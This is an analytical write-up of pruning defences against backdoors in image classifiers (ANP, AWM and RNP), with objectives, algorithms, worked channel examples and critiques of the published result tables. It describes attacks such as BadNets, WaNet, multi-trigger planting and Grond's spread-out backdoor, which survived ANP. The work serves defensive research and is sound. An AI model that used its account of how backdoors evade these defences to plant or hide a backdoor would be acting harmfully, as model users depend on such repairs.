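The mask multiplies the weights but not the bias, to protect clean accuracy. A pruned channel therefore still outputs a constant, which the defender can fold into the next layer's biases to make the network smaller.

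The formula also adds $\delta$ to the mask instead of multiplying the two, so even at a mask value of 0, the inner problem can restore the channel's weights, scaled by $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Because *m* and $\delta$ enter the second term only through their sum, the perturbed loss has the same gradient with respect to both. The inner problem moves $\delta_k$ to raise this loss, and the outer problem moves $m_k$ to lower it.

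ANP is therefore more selective than a rule that removes every sensitive channel. A channel that helps to recognise dogs is sensitive, because weakening it raises the loss. But its mask value then has a negative gradient, so the update pushes the value up towards 1. A mask value falls only when strengthening the channel would raise the loss, as with a channel that starts to signal "plane" on pictures of dogs.

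### The algorithm

Solving the inner problem exactly for every change of mask would take far too long. Wu and Wang replace the 300 steps of their first experiment with a single large one:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of up to 128 clean images, with random crops and flips.
3. Draw $\delta$ and $\xi$ for every channel at random, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
4. Compute the gradient of the perturbed loss, and move each $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
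5. Clip $\delta$ and $\xi$ back to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
6. Keeping the perturbation fixed, take one gradient step on the mask to lower the whole objective.
7. Clip the mask values to the range from 0 to 1, and go back to step 2.
8. After 2,000 rounds, remove every channel whose mask value is below a threshold and set the remaining values to 1.

The defaults are a budget of 0.4, a learning rate of 0.2 with momentum 0.9, and a threshold of 0.2. With 500 images, each pass takes four batches, so 2,000 rounds go through the clean set 500 times.

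Even a single step moves $\delta_k$ to an average of three quarters of its limit $\epsilon$, always on the side that the gradient indicated. Suppose the gradient for $\delta_k$ is positive. If the random draw was 0 or more, adding $\epsilon$ and clipping puts $\delta_k$ exactly at the limit. If the draw was negative, $\delta_k$ ends up between 0 and $\epsilon$.

For the mask update in step 6, take two channels with invented gradients, and ignore momentum. The first is idle on clean images, so its clean gradient is 0, and its perturbed gradient is 0.3. Its mask value goes from 1 to

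$$1-0.2\,(0.2\times 0+0.8\times 0.3)=0.952.$$

The second channel is useful, with a clean gradient of −0.05 and a perturbed gradient of −0.2. Its mask value would rise to 1.034, but step 7 returns it to 1. Over many batches, such updates widen the gap between the mask values of the two kinds of channel.

### Why the perturbation moves to batch normalisation

The formulas above apply the perturbation to a channel's weights and bias, but batch normalisation undoes any change that multiplies both by the same factor. It also undoes changes with unequal factors when the network computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch. The bias adds the same amount to every value in the channel, so subtracting the mean removes it whatever its size, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor on the weights. Every perturbation in the inner problem would then leave the network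 unchanged, and the mask would get no useful gradient from it.

Wu and Wang therefore perturb the two parameters that come after the normalisation. The scale $\gamma_k$ takes the place of the weights and the shift $\beta_k$ takes the place of the bias. If $z$ is the normalised value, the perturbed and masked channel outputs

$$h'_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((m_k+\delta_k)\,\gamma_k\,z+(1+\xi_k)\,\beta_k\big).$$

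### One channel worked through

For illustration, a backdoor channel might have a scale of 2 and a shift of −1, with a normalised value of 0.4 on a clean image and 3 on a triggered one. To make the channel fire, the worst perturbation within a budget of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the scale's multiplier and shrinks the negative shift by 40%.

| Input | Mask | Perturbation | Value before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
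| Clean, 0.4 | 1 | None | 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Clean, 0.4 | 1 | Worst case | 2.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Clean, 0.4 | 0 | Worst case | 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.28 | 0 |
| Triggered, 3 | 1 | None | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Triggered, 3 | 0 | None | 0 × 3 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

On clean images the channel outputs zero, so removing it would not change the ordinary loss. The perturbation activates the channel, and if its output leads to the target class, the loss rises and training lowers the mask value. At a mask value of 0, even the worst perturbation cannot activate the channel. The same mask also removes the channel's response of 5 to the trigger, although the defender has used only the clean input.

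The example also shows why the algorithm starts each round from a random perturbation. When the value before ReLU is negative, a small change to the scale or shift does not alter the output, so the gradient is 0 and its sign gives no direction. If the round started with no perturbation, step 4 would leave this channel unchanged. If the random draw instead gives $\delta_k=0.2$ and $\xi_k=-0.1$, the value before ReLU is 2.4 × 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.06, so the channel is active and step 4 moves both factors to the worst case in the second row. About 26% of random draws activate the channel on this input. The rest have no effect in that round, but the algorithm runs for 2,000 rounds, and a real channel takes many different values across the positions of an image.

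The mask value may not fall all the way, however. For an input of 0.4, the worst-case value before ReLU is 0.8*m* − 0.28, which reaches 0 at *m* = 0.35. Below that point the input no longer supplies a gradient. If every clean input were 0.4 or less, the mask value could settle near 0.35. Thresholding at 0.2 would then set it to 1 and restore the channel's full response to the trigger. A clean input of 0.5, the largest for which the original channel outputs 0, would bring the mask value down to 0.2. So whether ANP removes a backdoor channel can depend on how close the clean images come to activating it.

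### The results of 2021

Wu and Wang tested ANP against six attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images, and averaged the results over five runs. They used the same settings every time and did no fine-tuning after pruning. The table compares ANP with Fine-Pruning.

| Attack | ACC before | Fine-Pruning | ANP | ASR before | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
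| Blended | 94.8% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| IAB, all-to-one | 93.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| IAB, all-to-all | 94.1% | 92.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| CLB | 93.8% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| SIG | 93.6% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

On average, ANP lowered ASR by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47 points, while Fine-Pruning lowered them by 76.33 and 2.00 points. Much of the difference in ASR comes from the Blended attack, whose trigger covers the whole image, and the input-aware attack, whose trigger changes from one image to the next. Fine-Pruning did about as well as ANP on the two clean-label attacks, CLB and SIG. It also kept two points more accuracy on BadNets, the attack that accounts for 40% of ANP's total accuracy loss.

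Fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates reduced the attack success rate by an average of 94.55 points, close to ANP's result, but it also lowered accuracy by 7.04 points. ANP's main advantage over it is that the repaired model stays accurate. ANP took 241.5 seconds, compared with 93.8 for fine-tuning and 1,427.1 for Fine-Pruning. The result on the all-to-all attack is also informative because that attack has no single target class. ANP requires only that some channels raise the loss when strengthened, whichever classes the errors go to.

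The number of clean images affected accuracy much more than ASR. These are ANP's averages over the six attacks:

| Clean images | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.5% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 92.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 93.5% | 1.9% |

One would expect this from the objective, since a backdoor channel's sensitivity shows up on almost any image, but a small sample cannot show everything the other channels do. The figures for 50 images need some care, because the BadNets entry is identical to the one for 500 images, including its standard deviation, and one of them may be a copying error. Wu and Wang also write that ASR stays under 5% with 50 images, but their table lists 5.7% for the Blended attack.

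ANP has not always worked this well in other researchers' tests. When Xu and colleagues ran it with its default settings to compare it with BAN, ASR fell to 2.1% for BadNets but only to 97.2% for Blended. Their Blended attack was close to Wu and Wang's, with a random noise pattern at the same strength and a 5% poisoning ratio. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.4 points, so ANP probably removed few channels. In Wu and Wang's five runs, ANP had reduced ASR for Blended to 0.5% on average. The outcome evidently depends on details of the trained model or the defence's implementation that these descriptions leave out.

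### Learning a mask without the perturbation

Wu and Wang also tested on the BadNets model whether the perturbation is necessary. They set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the second term, so the masked network only has to classify clean images well. ASR stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no mask value came close to 0. With the perturbation, a group of mask values fell to 0 and ASR fell with them.

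The mask learned from clean images alone still had some use. Wu and Wang ranked the channels by mask value and removed them starting with the lowest. With either mask, ASR became low once they had removed more than about 5% of the channels. A backdoor channel is removed early if its mask value is even slightly below the others, and the clean loss seems to lower it enough for that. Perhaps backdoor channels activate weakly on a few clean images and do a little harm there.

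When more than 5% of channels were pruned, clean accuracy fell sharply with the mask learned from clean images alone, because its lowest values belonged to both backdoor and useful channels. Accuracy stayed fairly high with ANP's mask. The perturbation therefore seems to matter most for separating backdoor channels from useful ones, so that a defender can prune enough channels without knowing exactly where to stop.

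Some of this separation appears very early. After only 20 rounds, removing the 4% of channels with the lowest mask values left an ASR of 6.3% and clean accuracy of 86.7%. The ranking was still unreliable, and ASR rose again when Wu and Wang removed more than 10% of channels. After 100 rounds this rise had disappeared, and removing less than 8% of channels gave results comparable to those after 2,000 rounds.

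### Sensitive channels outside the backdoor

ANP assumes that the channels it turns down are the ones that carry the backdoor, but its objective does not guarantee this. The objective includes only the loss on clean images, with no trigger or target class, and strengthening a channel that has no part in the backdoor can also raise that loss. The clean model in the first experiment also made errors under perturbation, though fewer.

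After 2,000 rounds, Wu and Wang had to remove about one percentage point more of the channels to bring ASR down than after shorter runs. They conjecture that some sensitive channels unrelated to the backdoor receive low mask values late in the optimisation and so become candidates for pruning along with the backdoor channels. Strengthening the search with more steps in the inner problem also left more of the backdoor in place at the default budget, which they attribute to too many channels becoming suspicious at once.

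If a model has no backdoor, ANP makes this mistake with every channel it removes. Xu and colleagues recommend detecting a backdoor before trying to remove it, because repairs usually lower clean accuracy. But their detector, BAN, relies on the same sensitivity as ANP, so a backdoor that does not show it may escape both.

ANP can also miss a channel that carries the backdoor. The channel may need a much larger change than the budget allows before it fires on clean images, or the backdoor may be spread across so many channels that changing any one of them barely raises the loss. The Grond attack trains the backdoor to be spread out in this way, and it survived ANP almost intact.

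Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that both errors are common. They write that the channels picked out by ANP and four other defences often agree poorly with the trigger-activated change (TAC), which measures how far the real trigger moves each channel. They criticise all five methods together. Poor agreement does not by itself mean that a repair failed, because a channel can have a high TAC without the backdoor depending on it.

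Iwahana and colleagues' own method replaces the untargeted perturbation with one aimed at a specific class. For each class, they compute the smallest single shift in the final layer's input features that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. Training on a backdoor moves the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, so the target class should need an unusually small shift. In their experiments on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the shift for the target class correlated strongly with TAC. They then fine-tune the network to classify clean images correctly even with that shift added, which changes the weights without removing any channels.

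## How Adversarial Weight Masking learns its mask

Chai and Chen changed ANP in three ways to make Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM, called "AWN" in the IMS paper by Dunnett and colleagues). They leave the mask soft, perturb the images instead of the network, and add a penalty that pushes mask values towards 0.

### Two settings where ANP failed

Chai and Chen repeated ANP's first experiment on models with a BadNets backdoor. When they perturbed a ResNet-18 using plenty of clean images, it predicted the target class far more often than any other class. With only ten images, its predictions spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The perturbation no longer revealed the backdoor, and ANP's repair became much worse.

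A likely reason is that ANP's inner problem has about 9,600 numbers to set in a ResNet-18, two for each of the 4,800 channels. Many settings of these numbers would make the network misclassify ten images, and most of them need not involve the backdoor.

ANP's other failure was on a small network, a six-layer VGG. The perturbed model did not clearly favour the target class, and no pruning threshold gave both a low ASR and high clean accuracy. ANP lowered the VGG's accuracy from 86.0% to 73.2% with 500 images, and to 49.8% with 50.

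Neither failure is universal. Dunnett and colleagues note that the analysis of small clean sets covers only CIFAR-10, and Chai and Chen's own results on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, differ. With one image for each of the 43 classes, ANP kept the small VGG's clean accuracy above 95% against all six attacks. Four attacks still had an ASR between 16% and 38%, so ANP probably removed too little here, whereas on CIFAR-10 it damaged the model.

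### Building the objective

Chai and Chen's first change is to the mask. If $\theta$ holds the network's $d$ weights and $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$ is the average loss on the clean images $x$, they solve

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x;\,m\odot\theta)+\beta\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d}\mathcal{L}\big(x;\,(m+\delta)\odot\theta\big)\Big].$$

This is close to ANP's objective, but the mask is not rounded at the end, so the defender does not have to choose a threshold. In the worked example for ANP, a backdoor channel's mask value could settle at 0.35, and rounding would then restore the channel in full. If the defender keeps 0.35 instead, the channel's response to the trigger falls from 5 to 1.1.

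The second change replaces the perturbation of the weights with a perturbation $\Delta$ of the images:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x;\,m\odot\theta)+\beta\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau}\mathcal{L}(x+\Delta;\,m\odot\theta)\Big].$$

$\Delta$ has the shape of a single image (3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10), and the defender adds the same $\Delta$ to every clean image. $\tau$ limits the $L_1$ norm $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. A trigger is a change that works on almost any image, so a search for one change that works on all the clean images may find the trigger, or another pattern with a similar effect. The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search can only try to raise the loss, whichever classes the errors go to.

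Finally, Chai and Chen add the penalty:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x;\,m\odot\theta)+\beta\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1\le\tau}\mathcal{L}(x+\Delta;\,m\odot\theta)+\gamma\lVert m\rVert_1\Big].$$

Mask values are never negative, so $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is their sum. The default weights are 0.9 for the clean loss and 0.1 for the perturbed loss. Without the penalty, a channel's mask value would fall only if the channel raised the perturbed loss by more than nine times as much as it lowered the clean loss. With ANP's defaults, the increase would only have to be more than a quarter of the reduction.

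### The alternating algorithm

The defender alternates between searching for $\Delta$ and adjusting the mask:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Set $\Delta$ to 0.
3. Take a batch of clean images, add $\Delta$ to each, and move $\Delta$ one gradient step in the direction that raises the masked network's loss. Do this ten times.
4. If $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ exceeds $\tau$, multiply $\Delta$ by $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$.
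5. Keeping $\Delta$ fixed, move the mask one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective, and clip its values to the range from 0 to 1. Do this ten times.
6. Go back to step 2, for 100 rounds in total.

The algorithm in the paper has both signs reversed. It subtracts the gradient from $\Delta$ and adds it to the mask. As written, it would search for the change that makes the images easiest to classify and then for the mask that makes the network classify them worst. The steps above follow the objective instead.

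The search for $\Delta$ starts over in every round because the mask has changed since the last one. Once the mask has weakened the network's response to one pattern, the next search can find another.

Step 4 also affects what kind of pattern the search can find. An $L_1$ bound often favours changes to a few pixels, but only if the algorithm moves $\Delta$ to the nearest point within the bound. AWM rescales $\Delta$ instead, which limits the total size of the change without favouring a small patch over a faint pattern across the whole image. For example, if $\Delta$ has three non-zero entries, 6, 3 and 1, and the bound is 5, the nearest point is 4, 1 and 0, which drops the smallest entry. Rescaling gives 3, 1.5 and 0.5, which keeps the pattern's shape. Chai and Chen also tried an $L_2$ bound with ten images. Averaged over five attacks, clean accuracy was 73.7% and ASR 10.5%, compared with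 75.1% and 9.8% for the $L_1$ bound.

AWM starts from $\Delta=0$, so it lacks the random starting point that helps ANP activate idle channels. In networks that use ReLU, its first steps can follow only features that the clean images already activate, so AWM can reach the backdoor channel only if one of these steps activates it. The small VGG does not have this problem because it uses ELU, which still has a slope for negative values.

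The penalty can affect the mask even though its default coefficient, given in the paper's appendix, is $10^{-8}$ and adds almost nothing to the loss. Chai and Chen update the mask with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If they kept the usual Adam settings in PyTorch, the software library they used, a mask value whose only gradient comes from the penalty would fall by about 0.005 per step and reach 0 after about 200 of the 1,000 steps. The penalty would then remove channels that stay idle on both the clean and the perturbed images, much as Fine-Pruning does.

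In most of Chai and Chen's runs with one image per class, the backdoor disappeared early, and clean accuracy then fell slightly as training continued. A defender might do better by stopping early, but cannot measure the ASR to decide when to stop.

### One value per weight or one per filter

The objective has a mask value for every weight, but other details suggest one value per filter. Chai and Chen count by filter in their appendix, their algorithm returns "filter masks", and they suggest that a defender could use fewer masks by masking only the shallow layers. Dunnett and colleagues also describe one value per filter in their survey, and they group the method with channel-wise pruning in the IMS paper.

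The two readings lead to very different methods. With 3×3 filters throughout, the VGG's convolutional layers have 286,560 weights, about 640 per filter. With ten clean images, a mask on every weight has 28,656 unknowns per image, while a mask on every filter has 45. A mask on single weights can also change what a filter detects by removing only some of the filter's weights.

The choice also matters to anyone who reimplements AWM, because batch normalisation follows the masked convolutions. Unless it uses its stored averages, normalisation cancels a single fractional factor applied to a whole filter, but it does not undo unequal factors on the filter's weights.

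The mask seems more likely to have one value per filter, but this is unresolved. A layer has the same number of filters whichever kind of mask the defender uses.

### Results with one image per class

Chai and Chen's main claim is that AWM works with ten clean CIFAR-10 images, one from each class. They enlarged this set with random flips and crops. The table gives their 2022 results for a ResNet-18. Trojan-SQ uses a square and Trojan-WM uses a watermark, both of which the attacker optimises against the network's neurons. The two "inv" attacks use nearly invisible patterns.

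| Attack | ACC before | ANP | AWM | ASR before | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.83% | 60.35% | 76.46% | 97.90% | 32.83% | 8.98% |
| Trojan-SQ | 88.27% | 68.32% | 78.26% | 99.61% | 13.88% | 10.68% |
| Trojan-WM | 88.00% | 50.42% | 74.28% | 99.96% | 35.50% | 8.66% |
| $\ell_0$-inv | 88.23% | 63.42% | 69.94% | 100.0% | 22.46% | 10.18% |
| $\ell_2$-inv | 88.51% | 67.08% | 76.60% | 99.86% | 76.16% | 10.64% |

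All five ASR values for AWM are close to the 10% that Chai and Chen expect from a model without a backdoor. If the repaired models recognise triggered images of the target class as often as clean ones, between 1.4% and 3.5% of the other images are still misclassified as the target class. AWM lowers accuracy by an average of 13 points and ANP by 26, although Chai and Chen call AWM's loss minimal. I-BAU, a fine-tuning defence they also tested, left the ASR above 89% for every attack.

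These figures may not come from the default settings. Chai and Chen's (2022) code repository, *AWM*, gives an example command for BadNets with ten images that sets the bound on $\Delta$ to a tenth of the paper's default and the weight on the clean loss to 0.99.

On the small VGG, AWM's advantage over ANP is mostly in clean accuracy.

| Attack | Clean images | ACC, ANP | ACC, AWM | ASR, ANP | ASR, AWM |
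|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 73.2% | 78.2% | 13.8% | 11.9% |
| BadNets | 50 | 49.8% | 73.2% | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Trojan-SQ | 500 | 63.2% | 79.4% | 35.8% | 10.1% |
| Trojan-SQ | 50 | 40.1% | 72.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Trojan-WM | 500 | 55.6% | 82.6% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Trojan-WM | 50 | 46.8% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| $\ell_0$-inv | 500 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 30.2% | 20.5% |
| $\ell_0$-inv | 50 | 55.0% | 60.7% | 58.1% | 45.4% |
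| $\ell_2$-inv | 500 | 74.8% | 81.3% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| $\ell_2$-inv | 50 | 47.9% | 80.4% | 0.2% | 9.9% |

AWM fails against $\ell_0$-inv by Chai and Chen's own limit of 15% at every size below 5,000 images that they tested on this network. On the ResNet-18, the ASR for the same attack after AWM was 17.8% with 200 images, 12.7% with 100, 25.7% with 50 and 10.2% with ten. Fewer images should not make the repair easier, so differences of this size probably reflect chance or the settings.

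Chai and Chen also tested two compact networks, again with ten images.

| Network and attack | ACC before | ANP | AWM | ASR before | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, Blended | 88.8% | 52.0% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 85.3% | 2.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CLB | 87.7% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 22.1% | 9.7% |
| MobileNet-V2, WaNet | 93.8% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 91.0% | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| MobileNet-V2, WaNet all-to-all | 94.1% | 79.3% | 81.0% | 92.7% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
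| ShuffleNet-V2, Blended | 84.4% | 44.2% | 69.8% | 99.9% | 32.5% | 2.7% |
| ShuffleNet-V2, CLB | 83.4% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 99.8% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ShuffleNet-V2, WaNet | 89.9% | 64.4% | 76.4% | 99.2% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| ShuffleNet-V2, WaNet all-to-all | 89.6% | 72.6% | 75.8% | 84.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

AWM removes the Blended backdoor far more reliably than ANP, but MobileNet-V2 loses about 20 points of accuracy in three of its four rows.

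The 10% benchmark for attack success rate (ASR) suits only attacks with a single target class, so it makes the all-to-all results look better than they are. In an all-to-all attack that makes the model label each class as the next, a model without a backdoor would give the attacker's label only by accident. The repaired MobileNet-V2 misclassifies 19.0% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.1% of images would be assigned to the next class. The reported ASR is 13.4%, so part of the backdoor probably remains.

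On GTSRB, the accuracy ranking of AWM and ANP reverses. With one image per class, ANP kept the higher clean accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, covering six attacks on two networks. AWM's ASR ranged from 0.3% to 7.2% in the same tests. Chai and Chen's limit would be 3.5% for 43 classes, and AWM's ASR exceeds it in eight cases. That count is hard to interpret because the classes differ in size, and even a model without a backdoor would score above 1/43 on a large target class. In later and broader tests by Dunnett and colleagues, AWM did much worse than these figures suggest.

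### Which change does the work

Chai and Chen added their changes to ANP one at a time. The following figures average their ten-image results on the ResNet-18 over the same five attacks.

| Version | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| With a soft mask | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| With perturbed images as well | 75.7% | 11.8% |
| With the penalty as well (full AWM) | 75.1% | 9.8% |

The soft mask accounts for most of the fall in ASR, even though the version that uses it still perturbs the network. This fits poorly with the original explanation for ANP's failure. If perturbing the network with ten images revealed nothing about the backdoor, a soft mask learned from that perturbation should not remove it so well. Either the perturbation still provides useful information when the errors no longer tend towards the target class, or partly weakening many channels is enough to disable these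 backdoors.

Perturbing the images mainly protects accuracy, which rises by about nine points. Chai and Chen also credit it with lowering ASR, but at this sample size the average ASR barely changes. For both nearly invisible triggers, ASR rises by about four points.

The effect of the penalty is unclear. In this comparison, adding it lowered accuracy for four of the five attacks, although one of those falls has a plus sign in the published table. In a second experiment, Chai and Chen removed the penalty from the full method, which should give the same version as the third row of the first comparison. BadNets accuracy was 66.3% this time, compared with 80.4% before. That 14-point gap is much larger than the penalty's apparent effect. ANP's accuracy against BadNets also differs between two of the paper's tables, at 53.3% and 60.4%.

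The masks may also be closer to binary than the term "soft" suggests. For a small VGG with an all-to-all backdoor on GTSRB, most mask values fell in either the lowest or the highest interval of the range.

### Triggers that one added pattern cannot copy

How closely $\Delta$ can match a trigger depends on the attack. When the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, as in SIG, $\Delta$ can equal that pattern exactly. It can come close for Blended, where the attacker mixes a picture $t$ into each image $x$ at strength $a$. This changes the image by $a(t-x)$, and the term $at$ is the same for every image.

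A BadNets patch replaces pixels, so the change depends on their original values. A white patch raises a dark pixel of 0.2 by 0.8 but a bright one of 0.9 by only 0.1. A single $\Delta$ cannot match both changes exactly, but it can brighten the patch's corner in every image.

WaNet is much harder to copy because it moves pixels. Suppose the warp shifts values one pixel to the right, and two neighbouring pixels are 0.2 and 0.8 in one image but 0.8 and 0.2 in another. The right-hand pixel changes by −0.6 in the first image and by +0.6 in the second, so the average change is 0. In their survey, Dunnett and colleagues therefore classify WaNet as neither additive nor a replacement. Input-aware triggers pose a different problem. The attacker generates one for each image, and it is useless on other images, so a pattern that works on all of them cannot be such a trigger.

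Chai and Chen reply that AWM makes no assumption about the form of the trigger. In their view, the search for $\Delta$ and the penalty help to remove the network's "non-robust" features, the ones that small changes to an image can exploit. Their conference abstract likewise refers to recovering "non-robust perturbation patterns", where the paper has "trigger patterns". On this account, $\Delta$ does not have to look like the trigger as long as it acts through some of the same channels, so that a mask which blocks one also blocks the other.

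The paper's evidence is that AWM reduced WaNet's ASR from 99.2% to 7.5% on ShuffleNet-V2 and from 91.0% to 8.9% on MobileNet-V2. This shows that AWM can remove a backdoor even when $\Delta$ cannot copy its trigger, but it doesn't show that the search for $\Delta$ is responsible. ANP, which never changes the images, reduced the ASR to 4.8% on the same ShuffleNet-V2, though with 12 points less accuracy. Both defences also did a lot of general damage to these networks, which may be enough to stop a trigger as faint as WaNet's from working.

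WaNet also applies one fixed warp to every image. Chai and Chen count it as a dynamic trigger, but they tested no attack that generates a new trigger for each image, as SSBA and the input-aware attack do. By contrast, Dunnett and colleagues describe NPD, a later defence that learns a small filtering layer, as learning a separate perturbation for each clean image. They say it aims each perturbation at a guessed target class, which can be the model's second choice for that image.

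### Three triggers in one model

Because AWM estimates only one pattern at a time, an attacker who knows the method might plant several triggers and hope that some survive. Chai and Chen tested this attack on a ShuffleNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an overall poisoning ratio of 5%.

| | ACC | BadNets ASR | Trojan-WM ASR | $\ell_2$-inv ASR | Combined ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 84.86% | 95.80% | 99.52% | 99.15% | 99.83% |
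| AWM, 500 images | 77.02% | 9.54% | 8.19% | 13.16% | 10.38% |
| AWM, one image per class | 71.83% | 13.54% | 10.34% | 16.21% | 8.47% |

All three backdoors became much weaker. Chai and Chen suggest that once the mask has dealt with the most prominent trigger, the next search finds another, which is possible because every round starts with a new $\Delta$.

The combined column cannot match the paper's definition of it, which is the rate at which at least one of the three triggers fools the model. That rate can never be lower than the rate for any single trigger, but after both repairs the combined figure is lower than the figure for $\ell_2$-inv. With one image per class, the $\ell_2$-inv figure is also above the paper's 15% limit.

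This is a fairly weak test of AWM against an attacker who knows how it works. All three triggers are fixed patterns that a single $\Delta$ can imitate at least roughly, so planting several mainly gives the search more to find. Such an attacker would have more reason to use a trigger that changes from image to image.

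## Masks learned by unlearning and relearning

In every round, ANP looks for a damaging perturbation to the network, and AWM looks for one to the images. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) drops this repeated search. Its method, RNP, damages the network once by training it to fail on the clean set, then learns a mask that repairs the damage. The defender removes the channels that the mask turned down.

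### The two stages of RNP

In the unlearning stage, the defender changes all of the network's weights $\theta$ to raise the classification loss on the clean set $D$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),y\big).$$

This loss has no upper limit, so the defender stops when accuracy on the clean set falls to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. That took Li and colleagues 5 to 15 passes through the clean set. When they continued from the 10th pass to the 15th, ASR after the repair fell no further, and clean accuracy dropped a lot for four of the five attacks they tried.

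In the relearning stage, the defender freezes the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and learns one mask value per channel to lower the same loss:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;m\odot\hat\theta),y\big).$$

Every mask value starts at 1, and the defender clips the values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. After learning the mask on the damaged network, the defender discards that network and prunes the original, removing every channel whose mask value is below a threshold. RNP needs no fine-tuning afterwards.

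Li and colleagues give the second stage less freedom than the first. If relearning could also change every weight, it could undo the unlearning, and the defender would learn nothing about the backdoor. They tried all four combinations of weight-level and filter-level stages on a BadNets model. Only unlearning by weight followed by relearning by filter removed the backdoor effectively.

### Why a backdoor channel should get a low value

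Li and colleagues expect unlearning on clean images to erase mainly the clean features and leave the backdoor largely intact. In their account, relearning then repurposes the backdoor channels to make up for the lost features, and these channels' mask values fall towards 0. The last step is hard to follow, because a channel with a mask value near 0 contributes almost nothing and so can't make up for the lost features.

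Another of their observations suggests a simpler explanation. After unlearning, the backdoored models tended to assign every clean image to one class, which was the true target every time across ten attacks. Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs triggers, identified the target in 0% to 95% of cases, depending on the attack. The test covered only backdoored models, so it doesn't show which class a healthy model would favour. Activating the backdoor, as ANP's perturbation does, seems to be an easy way to make a model fail on clean images, and the mask can then repair the network by deactivating the backdoor.

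An invented network with two classes and two channels shows how this could work on a picture of a dog. The "dog" score equals the output of an ear channel, and the "plane" score is twice the output of a backdoor channel.

| | Original | After unlearning | After one mask step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear channel: mask value, output | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Backdoor channel: mask value, output | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0.24, 0.48 |
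| "Dog" score | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "Plane" score | 0 | 4 | 0.95 |

The mask step uses RNP's learning rate of 0.2, without momentum. The gradient would raise the ear channel's mask value to 1.19, but clipping returns it to 1. The mask cannot restore the ear channel, so it can lower the loss only by turning down the backdoor channel. In the original network, that channel outputs 0 on the dog, so removing it there does not change the network's output for that image.

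This account also covers all-to-all attacks, which have no single target class, because activating such a backdoor still pushes each image towards a wrong class. Against an all-to-all BadNets attack, RNP cut ASR from 92.2% to 1.2% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 92.6%.

The separation between backdoor channels and the rest is much less clean than in the example. For a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18, Li and colleagues report what happened at different thresholds:

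| Threshold | Channels removed | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 93.4% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 93.4% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.8% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 91.2% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 86.9% | 0% |

No mask value was below 0.2, and removing the five channels with the lowest values did nothing to the backdoor. The backdoor collapsed only when 18 more channels, with values between 0.65 and 0.7, were also removed. Ranking channels by mask value was therefore good enough to clear the backdoor with few removals, but the backdoor channels did not have the near-zero values that the original explanation would suggest.

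Unlearning and relearning are both necessary. When Li and colleagues learned the mask without unlearning first, ASR stayed above 90% for all five attacks they tested. This agrees with Wu and Wang's test of ANP without its perturbation. Pruning after unlearning but without relearning brought ASR close to 0 for most attacks but left clean accuracy between 12% and 41%. When they replaced unlearning with ordinary training on wrong labels, the defence worked against SIG, but the input-aware attack still had an ASR of 76.1%.

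### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues compared RNP with ANP on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using 500 clean images. They chose RNP's threshold so that clean accuracy dropped by about two points. Before the repair, ASR was above 90% for every attack except Adap-Blend (71.9%), and clean accuracy averaged 93.5%.

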